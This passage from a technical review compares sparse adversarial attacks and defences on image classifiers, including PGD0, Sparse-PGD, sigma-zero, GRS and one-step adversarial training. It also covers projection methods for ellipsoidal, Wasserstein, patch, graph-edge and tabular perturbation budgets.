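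Accepting only improvements can also leave the attack stuck when no swap of the current size lowers the margin. Late in the search, it tries swapping only one or two pixels at a time. The paper finds that the effect of a swap is very close to the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing another, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This suggests that single swaps are easy to judge separately. The comparison does not test whether two new pixels can help together when neither helps alone, which is the case that would trap the search.

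The diagnostics do not explain why GRS beats Sparse-RS on one of two models trained against Sparse-PGD and matches it on the other. On both models, the gradient ranks pixels in roughly the wrong order, and the gradient-based proposals are no better than random ones by any single-step measure. The paper's promised code and results for individual images are not yet available, so other researchers cannot check where the advantage comes from.

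## What the measurements show about sparse attacks and defences

The theory does not establish how often PGD₀ gets stuck badly enough to matter. Zhong and Liu tested this on 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 20 pixels, running nearly every attack on the whole test set. The table gives robust accuracy for eight of the models. Sparse-AutoAttack, in the last column, is an ensemble of Sparse-RS and the two versions of Sparse-PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that teaches a model to classify clean images correctly and to give similar predictions on clean and perturbed images.

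| Training | Clean | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity (GD) | 87.4% | 25.2% | 40.4% | 6.1% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| Against L2 (HAT) | 90.6% | 22.5% | 49.5% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Against L1 (APGD) | 80.7% | 39.8% | 55.6% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
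| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 2.9% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 67.9% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

With a budget of 20 pixels, PGD₀ works well on the model with ordinary training, probably because so many sets of 20 pixels fool that model that a mediocre set is enough. With only 10 pixels, the model's accuracy is 11.5% under PGD₀ and 0.5% under Sparse-PGD with projected gradients. The gap is also wide on models with some robustness. GD, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations with extra generated images, has an accuracy of 25.2% under PGD₀, 9.0% under Sparse-PGD with projected gradients and 5.3% under the ensemble.

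A lack of compute does not explain these results. Each version of Sparse-PGD ran for 10,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu gave PGD₀ 300 iterations per run instead of its default 20, with five restarts and ten attacks (one untargeted and nine targeted), or up to 15,000 iterations per image. On 1,000 images and the most robust model, PGD₀ took 750 minutes and each version of Sparse-PGD took 42 to 45. More restarts don't close the gap either. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, PGD₀ ran 100 restarts of 100 steps each and still left GD with 23.7% on a subset of the test images, compared with 9.4% for Sparse-PGD with projected gradients.

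### Which change to PGD₀ helped

Sparse-PGD differs from PGD₀ in several ways, so the scores above don't show which difference matters. Zhong and Liu therefore added the changes one at a time, testing the attack on another L1-trained model.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate mask and stored changes | 58.0% |
| Continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
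| New random scores when the mask stalls | 18.1% |

Separating the mask from the changes made the attack weaker. The attack improved when it could accumulate small updates in the scores, as the account of frozen supports would predict. Adding random redraws then lowered robust accuracy by almost 16 more points, so the mask was still getting stuck without them. Even without the redraws, the scores did slightly better than PGD₀ with all its restarts and targeted runs, which left this model with 37.1% robust accuracy, though this comparison covers only one model.

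### Why the ensemble includes a black-box attack

Sparse-AutoAttack runs Sparse-PGD with unprojected gradients, then with projected gradients, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Once an attack fools the model on an image, the later ones skip that image. The ensemble is modelled on AutoAttack but leaves out its adaptive step size, momentum and special loss, because Zhong and Liu found that none helped under L0. Targeted attacks were also weaker than untargeted ones for the same total number of gradient computations.

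Neither kind of attack is reliably stronger. Sparse-PGD, the white-box attack, finds more errors on the models trained against L1 and L2, while Sparse-RS, the black-box attack, finds more on those trained against L-infinity and L0. The difference is largest on the model trained with Sparse-PGD, which keeps 75.3% accuracy under the stronger version of Sparse-PGD but only 36.2% under Sparse-RS. If the ensemble had not included Sparse-RS, this model would have appeared about twice as robust.

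Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial perturbations exist. They attribute it to the nonconvex budget, under which projection often moves an update far from the gradient's direction. But the budget is the same for every model, and Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS on some of them, so the training must matter too. This fits the earlier finding that on models trained with Sparse-PGD, ranking candidate pixels by gradient puts them in roughly the wrong order.

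The comparison between the two kinds of attack also depends on how one counts compute. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an iteration of Sparse-PGD takes three times as much as a Sparse-RS query, so comparing them at equal iterations favours Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS took longer to run, however, at 59 minutes on the same 1,000 images. Zhong and Liu tuned Sparse-RS, and their settings beat its original ones. They also report that it was still finding new errors at 10,000 queries, so the ensemble's figures would probably fall further with a longer search.

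Sparse-RS is much weaker with few queries. Below about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was much stronger on most models, and adversarial training with 20 iterations of Sparse-RS gave almost no robustness. Sparse-RS is therefore useful for testing a model but not for training one.

### False robustness from PGD₀

Evaluating only with PGD₀ would wrongly rank the model trained with PGD₀ above GD, which never trained on sparse perturbations. The PGD₀-trained model keeps 56.0% accuracy under PGD₀, more than twice as much as GD, but only 2.4% under the ensemble, less than half as much as GD.

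Judging the attack requires holding the model fixed. The drop in robust accuracy from 56.0% to 2.4% means that PGD₀ missed a perturbation of at most 20 pixels for at least 53.6% of the test images. Training against PGD₀ made it miss more perturbations, since the network learned to resist those that PGD₀ finds but remained vulnerable to others. CornerSearch, the slow black-box search that Croce and Hein published alongside PGD₀ in 2019, could have exposed this, since it lowers the model's robust accuracy to 16.5% on 1,000 images.

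Defences should be compared under the same attack, here the ensemble. Replacing PGD₀ with Sparse-PGD in training raises robust accuracy from 2.4% to 36.2% with plain adversarial training, and from 4.5% to 61.7% with TRADES. The choice of attack may not account for all of these gains. Zhong and Liu trained the Sparse-PGD models against more changed pixels than they allowed in the test, but kept Croce and Hein's settings for PGD₀. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the training budget for the Sparse-PGD models as 120 pixels. The comparison doesn't show how robust a network trained with PGD₀ at that budget would be.

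The models trained with Sparse-PGD also appear more robust than they are when tested with the same attack. With plain training, robust accuracy is 75.3% under Sparse-PGD but 36.2% under the ensemble. With TRADES, the figures are 81.7% and 61.7%. Training with a better attack therefore produced real robustness, but that attack alone does not measure it reliably.

The pattern holds on two other datasets, although Zhong and Liu used only 500 test images for each. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they let the attacks change up to 200 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. The ensemble reduced the accuracy of the PGD₀-trained model to 1.8% and that of the Sparse-PGD-trained model to 61.2%. On German traffic signs, with 600 changed pixels allowed, the figures were 0.0% and 85.4%. With 500 images, the standard error of a result near 60% is about 2 percentage points, far too small to explain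 these differences.

### σ-zero on 18 models

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, on two models for handwritten digits, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. In their main comparison, they counted changed entries rather than changed pixels. Each run took 1,000 steps.

The table compares σ-zero with FMN, a fast minimum-norm attack, and with a version of the Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The success column gives the share of images that σ-zero fooled the model on by changing at most 24 entries.

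| Model | σ-zero success, 24 entries | Median entries, σ-zero | Median, FMN | Median, BB | Seconds per image, σ-zero | Seconds, BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.2% | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 76.5% | 11 | 26 | 16 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L1-trained | 38.6% | 32 | 52 | 34 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 82.6% | 5 | 12 | 7 | 1.2 | 232 |
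| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained transformer | 50.7% | 23 | 58 | 31 | 5.7 | 178 |

σ-zero found smaller perturbations than FMN on every model where the median was above zero. FMN ran in similar or slightly less time. BB came closer but was much slower, especially on ImageNet, although it made about the same number of passes through the network.

Cinà and colleagues stress that σ-zero eventually succeeded on 100% of images for all 18 models. This is a weak test because it sets no limit on the number of changed entries, and several less effective attacks also passed it. Their test with the search cut to 100 steps was more informative. σ-zero still succeeded on every image, but the median number of entries it changed on the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model rose from 11 to 16.

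Their success rates also include images that the model misclassifies before any attack, which count as having a perturbation size of zero. On two robust ImageNet models, the median perturbation size was zero for every attack, meaning that about half of the 1,000 test images needed no change. This is hard to reconcile with the clean accuracies of 55.6% and 64.0% that Cinà and colleagues list for those models, so the medians may be due to a difference in the images or how they were prepared.

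### σ-zero under a fixed budget

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, with the budget again counted in entries. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a perturbation within the budget. The white-box attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, and Sparse-RS got 2,000 queries because it has no backward pass. The table shows success rates on four CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 24 entries.

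| Training | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity | 38.2% | 72.5% | 66.4% | 66.3% | 77.1% |
| Against L2 | 32.4% | 59.2% | 58.9% | 64.8% | 75.1% |
| Against L1, Croce and Hein | 23.0% | 30.9% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| Against L1, a later method | 34.4% | 49.4% | 50.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |

By their count, σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 configurations. The exception is the model in the last row, where Sparse-PGD with unprojected gradients was slightly ahead at all three budgets. On the ImageNet transformer with 100 entries, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS.

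The ranking is very different in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which counts changed pixels and gives each attack 10,000 iterations or queries. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models with a 20-pixel budget, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images unbroken, while Sparse-AutoAttack left 5% to 14%. On one L2-trained model, σ-zero left 26.9%, while even PGD₀ left only 15.1%.

Much of this reversal probably comes from whether the attack counts pixels or individual values. An attack designed for pixels can change all three channels of 20 pixels, or 60 values. σ-zero tries to change as few values as possible and gains nothing from placing them in the same pixel, so it wastes some of a pixel budget. The iteration count also matters, because 1,000 steps is a tenth of what Zhong and Liu gave Sparse-PGD. Cinà and colleagues make a more cautious claim for 2,500 and 5,000 steps, which is that σ-zero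 remains competitive.

But the unit cannot explain everything, because it should also weaken σ-zero on ImageNet, where σ-zero did slightly better on one robust model. With 50 changed pixels, it left 6.9% of images unbroken on that model, compared with 7.6% for Sparse-AutoAttack. On the robust transformer, σ-zero was again far behind, at 37.2% compared with 28.4%. In both papers, the proposed attack performs better under the unit it was designed for, so an evaluator should choose an attack that matches the threat instead of relying on one overall ranking.

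### GRS against the ensemble

GRS is the latest alternative to the ensemble. It uses the gradient to propose whole-pixel changes and keeps only those that lower the margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the two attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 settings and five ImageNet models. The table gives robust accuracy with 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

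| Model | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| L2-trained ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Sparse-PGD-trained | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet transformer | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the 18 settings, roughly level in nine, and weaker in one, the L2-trained ResNet-18. The ensemble's results are close to those of Zhong and Liu despite the different test images, which supports both sets of measurements. But combining the ensemble with GRS lowers the most robust model's score from 61.3% to 56.3%, so the ensemble alone overestimates that model's robustness.

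GRS beats the ensemble using the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the ensemble can use up to 70,000. An earlier version of GRS, given almost the same compute as the ensemble, was significantly stronger on eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, level on four and weaker on one. It reduced the most robust model's accuracy to 55.3%, lower than GRS and the ensemble did in combination. GRS ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than running all three members of the ensemble in full, partly because the official Sparse-RS code is slow.

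Tuning may still have helped GRS. Its settings came from searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that were not in the final test, but some of the models in those searches were also used in the test. The developers compared nine variants on two ImageNet models and kept the best, while the competing attacks mostly ran with the settings in their own scripts. On the final ImageNet images, the chosen settings improved the attack by 2.3 and 2.8 points on the two models used for selection and by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three.

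All these experiments use image classifiers, mostly for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They don't show which attack would do best on malware or text, where the allowed values are different.

### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training with Sparse-PGD takes 20 attack steps for every weight update. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried to reduce this to one. Robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with plain adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES.

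The failure of plain training is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but has little or no robustness to stronger ones. It also occurs under L-infinity and L2 constraints, where earlier work traced it to perturbations of the wrong size. There, the perturbation may point in a useful direction but overshoot the region where the network makes errors, so a smaller step in the same direction can fool the network.

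Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also happens under L0. They computed one-step perturbations of 20 pixels and multiplied them by a factor between 0 and 1.

| Factor | 0 (clean) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a one-step-trained model | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

No factor lowered accuracy below 69.1%, but Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0%. The network classified the fully perturbed images more accurately than the clean ones. Zhong and colleagues also found that the one-step and Sparse-AutoAttack perturbations differ in many entries, and they conclude that the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels.

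This explanation is plausible because a single step gives the attack little chance to correct its choice of pixels. With one step, Sparse-PGD updates its random initial scores only once, whereas 20 steps allow it to replace pixels that turn out not to help. But the scaling test is incomplete because it only tries colours on a straight line between each pixel's original and perturbed colours. A more direct test would keep the pixels fixed and search over all their possible colours.

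Methods that prevent catastrophic overfitting under L-infinity by correcting the step size or aligning gradients were ineffective or insufficient for sparse perturbations. Using a larger pixel budget during training helped somewhat, presumably because it covered more of the important pixels, but it made training unstable. One model trained with 120 pixels classified only 32.5% of clean images correctly and still had no robustness to the attack ensemble.

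### The uneven loss surface

Zhong and colleagues argue that L0 training is also harder because the adversarial loss changes abruptly with the network's weights. This loss surface is a function of the weights, unlike the surface that an attack climbs by changing an image. For weights θ₁ and θ₂, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the corresponding worst perturbations. If the network's outputs are smooth enough, the gradients of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights satisfy

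‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the network. When θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, the first term shrinks to zero, but the others need not. A tiny weight update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, and the training gradient then jumps.

The budget limits how far apart two perturbations can be. For the CIFAR-10 training budgets that Zhong and colleagues list, geometry gives a maximum Euclidean distance of about 26.8 for L0 with 120 pixels, 6.9 for L1 with ε = 24, 3.5 for L-infinity with ε = 8/255, and 1 for L2 with ε = 0.5. These limits allow larger jumps under L0 but don't prove that they occur.

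Zhong and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss using the ten largest eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. They also plotted the loss while moving the weights along the two directions of greatest curvature. The L0 surface was the most uneven of the four, even with a budget of one pixel, and its curvature increased with the budget.

The bound does not explain the one-pixel result, because two one-pixel perturbations of a colour image can be at most √6 (about 2.4) apart, which is less than the maximum under L1 or L-infinity. The L0 model was also trained with a plain one-step method, while the L1 and L-infinity models were trained with methods designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Part of the difference may come from those methods, and the uneven surface could be a result of the overfitting as well as a cause.

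Another experiment gives some evidence that the two are linked. Training with 20-step Sparse-PGD normally stops each attack as soon as it fools the network. When Zhong and colleagues removed this early stopping, the gradients became much larger and catastrophic overfitting occurred even with 20 steps. But early stopping also changes which perturbations the network sees, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the surface.

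### What loss smoothing gained

To smooth the loss, Zhong and colleagues used soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, and a training loss that combines clean and perturbed images. TRADES does both, using the network's prediction on the clean image as the soft label for the perturbed one. Self-adaptive training takes its soft labels from a running average of earlier predictions. Zhong and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the training images. All the models in the table were trained with one attack step, and the figures are robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 20 pixels.

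| Addition | Plain training | Mixed loss | TRADES | TRADES loss in the attack too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Self-adaptive training | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

Soft labels made the biggest difference. Mixing the losses alone did not prevent catastrophic overfitting, while self-adaptive training, which uses soft labels, raised the robust accuracy of plain training from 0.0% to 29.3%. The best combination reached 63.0%, slightly above the 61.7% of the original 20-step TRADES model, and trained in 50 minutes instead of five and a half hours. However, its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 82.5% compared with 89.8%.

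A fairer comparison is with a 20-step model given the same additions, which reaches 65.5% robust accuracy and 82.2% clean accuracy. The extra 19 steps therefore gain 2.5 points. Self-adaptive labels alone raised the robust accuracy of plain 20-step training from 36.2% to 55.5%, closing more than half of the gap to the best 20-step model. How the network trains on the perturbations can therefore matter as much as the number of attack steps used to find them.

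Gradient attacks also overestimate the robustness of the smoothed one-step model by less. It scores 67.2% against Sparse-PGD, 4.2 points above its score against the ensemble, while the gap for the original 20-step TRADES model is 20 points. The same research group developed the training attack, the defence and the ensemble, so tests by other groups would be valuable. GRS lowered the original TRADES model's score by about 3 points, but its evaluation did not include the smoothed model.

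## Constraints for which the projection itself is hard to compute

The L0 budget defines a nonconvex set, but projecting onto it requires only a sort. For some convex sets, every proposal has exactly one nearest point, but no closed-form expression gives it, so the attack must compute it numerically at each step. Limits on patches, graph edges and linked table columns add nonconvexity or discrete choices to this difficulty.

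### Ellipsoidal budgets

An L2 budget treats all directions alike. An ellipsoidal budget makes some directions more expensive than others:

δᵀMδ ≤ ε²,

where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, use such a budget to shape perturbations by position and spatial frequency. They describe a perturbation with a Gabor frame, a collection of short wave patterns that outnumber the pixels. M adds up the squared strength of the perturbation in each pattern and gives less weight to patterns that largely duplicate others.

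The projection of a proposal u that exceeds the budget is

(I + 2λM)⁻¹u

for a single number λ > 0. The eigenvectors of M are the axes of the ellipsoid. Along an axis with eigenvalue μ, the projection divides the component of u by 1 + 2λμ, so it shrinks the expensive directions most. The size of the result falls steadily as λ grows, and bisection finds the λ at which it equals the budget. The eigendecomposition depends only on M, so an attack can compute it once and reuse it.

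For example, take the budget δ₁² + 4δ₂² ≤ 1 and the proposal (1, 1). Scaling the proposal down to the boundary, which gives the correct projection for an L2 budget, gives about (0.45, 0.45) here, at distance 0.78 from the proposal. The actual projection is about (0.69, 0.36), at distance 0.71.

The projection is hard to compute because M is so large. One colour channel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so M would have 2.5 billion entries. Kouni and colleagues avoid this by applying a much smaller matrix to the rows and columns of the image separately. If a component of the perturbation has eigenvalue μ along the rows and ν along the columns, the exact projection divides it by 1 + 2λμν. Their printed formula for images divides it by (1 + 2λμ)(1 + 2λν) instead. For example, the budget weights components with eigenvalue pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) equally, because μν is 1 for both. With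 2λ = 1, the exact projection halves both components, while the printed formula divides the first by 4 and the second by 6.25. With a suitable λ, the printed formula still gives a point that meets the budget, but it is generally not the nearest one.

Another problem is that clipping to the pixel range can push a perturbation over budget. Kouni and colleagues clip the finished image, which is harmless under L2 because clipping only shortens the perturbation. But when an ellipsoid is tilted relative to the pixel axes, clipping can increase the perturbation's size as the ellipsoid measures it. For example, under the measure δ₁² + δ₂² − 1.8δ₁δ₂, the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) has size 0.002, but if clipping removes the second change, the size rises to 0.01.

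On ImageNet models with ordinary training, the perturbations fooled a model other than the one attacked in 74.5% of cases on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Kouni and colleagues gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the L-infinity box, but sets of equal volume can allow changes of different sizes. In 50,176 dimensions, a ball with the volume of that box has a radius of about 1.7, enough to change a single pixel across its whole range. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the Gabor patterns.

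### Limiting how far brightness moves

A Wasserstein budget limits the movement of brightness between pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed it in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* to cover small shifts, rotations and distortions. The Wasserstein distance treats pixel values as mass, and a transport plan Π specifies how much mass moves from each pixel i to each pixel j. Each unit moved is weighted by Cᵢⱼ, such as the distance between the two pixels. The size of a perturbation is the smallest total Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ among all plans that turn the original image into the perturbed one.

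If the total mass is 1, a budget of 0.1 allows an attacker to move 10% of it by one pixel. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel requires a budget of only about 1, even though it can change many pixel values completely. Making the whole picture slightly greyer is a very small change under L-infinity but can require a large budget here, because mass may have to move across the image.

The allowed set is convex because the average of two plans produces the average of their images at the average of their costs. But even measuring a perturbation requires solving a linear program with one variable per pair of pixels, which is over a million for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image. The projection adds a quadratic objective to that problem, and Wong and colleagues considered an exact solution to require too much computation to repeat at every PGD step. They added an entropy term, which favours spread-out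 plans and allows a fast solution by Sinkhorn iteration. They also let mass move only to nearby pixels.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested this approximation on two random vectors at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. Projecting one of them onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a point at distance 0.5. The approximation returned points at distances between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the approximation moved it to between 0.36 and 0.56 from the centre.

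This error is worse than the L1 shortcut's, because the L1 shortcut leaves allowed perturbations unchanged. Here every projection pulls the perturbation towards the clean image, which cancels the gradient steps if they are small. Wu and colleagues found that, with this projection, PGD with small steps hardly lowered accuracy. Weakening the entropy term reduces the error but requires more iterations, and weakening it too far causes numerical failures.

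### An exact projection of the transport plan

Wu and colleagues run PGD on the plan Π instead of the image. Each row of the plan must be nonnegative and sum to its pixel's original value, and the total cost must stay within the budget. The projection maps G, the plan after a gradient step, back to a plan that meets these constraints.

1. Choose a trial price λ and subtract λCᵢⱼ from every entry of G.
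2. In each row, subtract a common threshold and set negative entries to zero, so that the row has the required sum. Sorting finds the threshold, as for L1.
3. Compute the total cost. Raise λ if the plan is over budget and lower it otherwise, using bisection.

Suppose a pixel has mass 1, which can stay, move one pixel or move two, at transport costs of 0, 1 and 2 per unit of mass. The gradient step gives the row (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), and the budget is 0.5. With no penalty on transport cost (λ = 0), projection changes the row to (0.33, 0.23, 0.43), which costs 1.1. With λ = 0.3, most of the mass that would have moved two pixels stays where it started, so the row becomes (0.63, 0.23, 0.13) and the cost falls to 0.5.

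The search usually took 15 rounds of bisection. Dykstra's algorithm could solve the same problem, but Wu and colleagues found it very slow in some cases. Their projection finds the nearest allowed plan exactly, but the resulting image may not be the nearest allowed image. This matters little for the attack, which still maximises the same loss over the same images, only in different coordinates.

At a budget of 0.005, PGD with the exact projection reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%. PGD with the Sinkhorn approximation reduced it to 85.7% at the original setting and 65.6% at the best setting that ran without numerical problems. Each iteration was also five to seven times faster with the exact projection than with the Sinkhorn approximation. A Frank-Wolfe attack reduced accuracy to 3.7% and was faster still.

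### Lost mass and dimmed images

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) identified two errors in how the original attack defined and enforced its budget. The definition normalised each image before measuring the distance, so it ignored overall brightness. Dividing all pixel values by 30 left the distance at zero but made the network that Wong and colleagues trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassify 86% of handwritten digits. Hu and colleagues therefore require the total mass to stay the same.

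The other error is clipping to the pixel range. Clipping a value of 1.2 to 1 removes 0.2 of mass, and the Wasserstein distance is defined only between images of equal mass. Normalising the images again can increase the distance. The original attack often used less than half its budget, which hid the problem. With stronger attacks, clipping left images over budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

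Hu and colleagues added an upper limit on each pixel to the Sinkhorn problem itself. This raised the running time on the digits from 34 to 78 minutes, and starting each projection from the previous solution reduced it to 38 minutes. Their projection is still approximate, and for attacks they stop once the excess is below 1% of the budget.

The improvement came from changes to the gradient step as well as better projection. Hu and colleagues attacked Wong and colleagues' Wasserstein-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 100 divided by the number of pixels. The network was 82% accurate under the original attack. Longer steps lowered its accuracy to 55%, and using the gradient itself instead of its sign lowered it to 20%.

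### Counting patches that overlap

An attacker with a few stickers can change a few connected patches, so the natural budget is the number of patches. If the patches come from a fixed, non-overlapping grid, or are whole rows or whole columns, the gain rule for L0 still works, with the gains summed over each patch.

Keeping the k patches with the highest total gains fails when patches may lie anywhere, because they can overlap. Suppose four pixels in a line have gains of 3, 4, 4 and 3, and k = 2 with patches two pixels wide. The middle patch has the highest total, 8, and the outer patches have 7 each. The rule keeps the middle patch and one outer patch, which share a pixel and together cover a gain of 11. The two outer patches together cover 14. Choosing the best patch first and then the best addition to it also gives 11.

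Even checking the budget can be difficult, because it requires finding the smallest number of patches that cover the changed pixels. For arbitrary groups of pixels, this is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Zhong and Liu avoid the count by extending Sparse-PGD, their attack that keeps the mask separate from the stored changes, from pixels to patch positions. The mask v now has one entry for each position where a patch fits, or 30 × 30 = 900 entries for 3 by 3 patches in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack selects the k positions with the highest scores and stamps a 3 by 3 block of ones at each. It then adds the blocks and caps the sum at 1 to get an ordinary pixel mask. The stamping is a transposed convolution, a standard neural-network operation, so the attack can pass gradients back through it. Replacing the block with another pattern gives perturbations shaped like stars or letters.

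Three counts are relevant, and they satisfy

fewest patches that cover the perturbation ≤ selected patches that contain a change ≤ selected positions ≤ k.

The first inequality holds because the selected patches that contain a change already cover the whole perturbation. The attack therefore never exceeds the true budget, but it may waste part of it. For example, if it selects all three positions on the line of four pixels, it uses three patches where two would cover the same pixels.

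To measure the waste, Zhong and Liu divided the first count by the second, for random perturbations and for attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With fewer than five 3 by 3 patches, the ratio was above 0.95 for both, and it fell as the number of patches grew. The attack therefore seldom selects redundant patches at small budgets. The selected patches may still not be the best ones, because the backward pass ignores the cap, so a pixel that one patch already covers still adds its full gradient to the score of every other patch containing it.

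### A penalty on groups

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, drop the limit k and add a penalty for each group of entries that changes:

Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖² / (2σ²))), summed over all groups G.

Here δ_G contains the changes inside the group. For small σ, a group counts as almost 1 if it contains any noticeable change and 0 if it contains none.

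Because the windows overlap, the penalty is smaller for connected changes than for scattered ones. With a 3 by 3 window at every position, and ignoring the image borders, one changed pixel lies in 9 windows. Nine pixels scattered far apart touch 81 windows, while nine pixels in a solid 3 by 3 block touch only 25. The penalty counts the windows that a perturbation touches, which is easy to compute, instead of the fewest windows needed to cover it. These counts can differ. A single pixel and a solid 3 by 3 block each fit in one window, but the penalty is 9 for the pixel and 25 for the block.

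Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The number of groups has no limit, so this figure does not measure how often the attack would succeed with, for example, two patches.

### Choosing edges in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using their features and connections. An attacker may add or delete at most k edges. Each pair of nodes has a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker adds or deletes the edge between them and 0 otherwise. A graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million such variables.

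Projection onto these binary choices is easy to compute. Setting sᵢ to 1 instead of 0 reduces the squared distance from a proposed value uᵢ by 2uᵢ − 1, so the nearest point flips up to k edges, those with the largest values above ½. As with L0, the search is the difficult part, because an unflipped edge's value must rise above ½ in a single step or the projection resets it to zero.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore let each sᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, with a sum of at most k. This set is convex, and its projection has the same form as the L1 projection with the pixel range,

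sᵢ = max(0, min(uᵢ − λ, 1)),

and bisection finds λ. For u = (1.4, 0.9, 0.3) and k = 2, λ is 0.1 and the projection is (1, 0.8, 0.2). Small steps can now add up. At the end, the attack treats the values as probabilities, samples several binary graphs and keeps the best one within the budget.

A sample can exceed the budget even when the relaxed point satisfies it. If k = 10 and twenty edges each have the value 0.5, a sample flips ten edges on average, but about 41% of samples flip more than ten, and the attack has to discard them.

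Rounding can also lose the entire effect. With two possible edges, k = 1 and the loss 4s₁s₂, the best relaxed point, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 1, but every binary choice within the budget has a loss of 0. Drawing more samples does not help, because the loss of 1 depends on including half of each edge, which a real graph cannot do. If the loss were convex in s, some best relaxed point would be a corner of the relaxed set. All the corners are binary when k is a whole number, so rounding that point would lose nothing. However, a graph network's loss need not be convex in s, and a gradient search may stop at a different point.

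### Columns that depend on each other

In a table, each column usually has its own valid range, and an attack can clip values to these ranges as it would clip pixels. But columns can depend on one another. Suppose a loan application lists an income of 50,000, a debt of 20,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. An attack that raises the income to 52,000 and lowers the ratio to 0.30 may keep every column in its range, but the true ratio would be 0.385, so a simple consistency check would reject the application.

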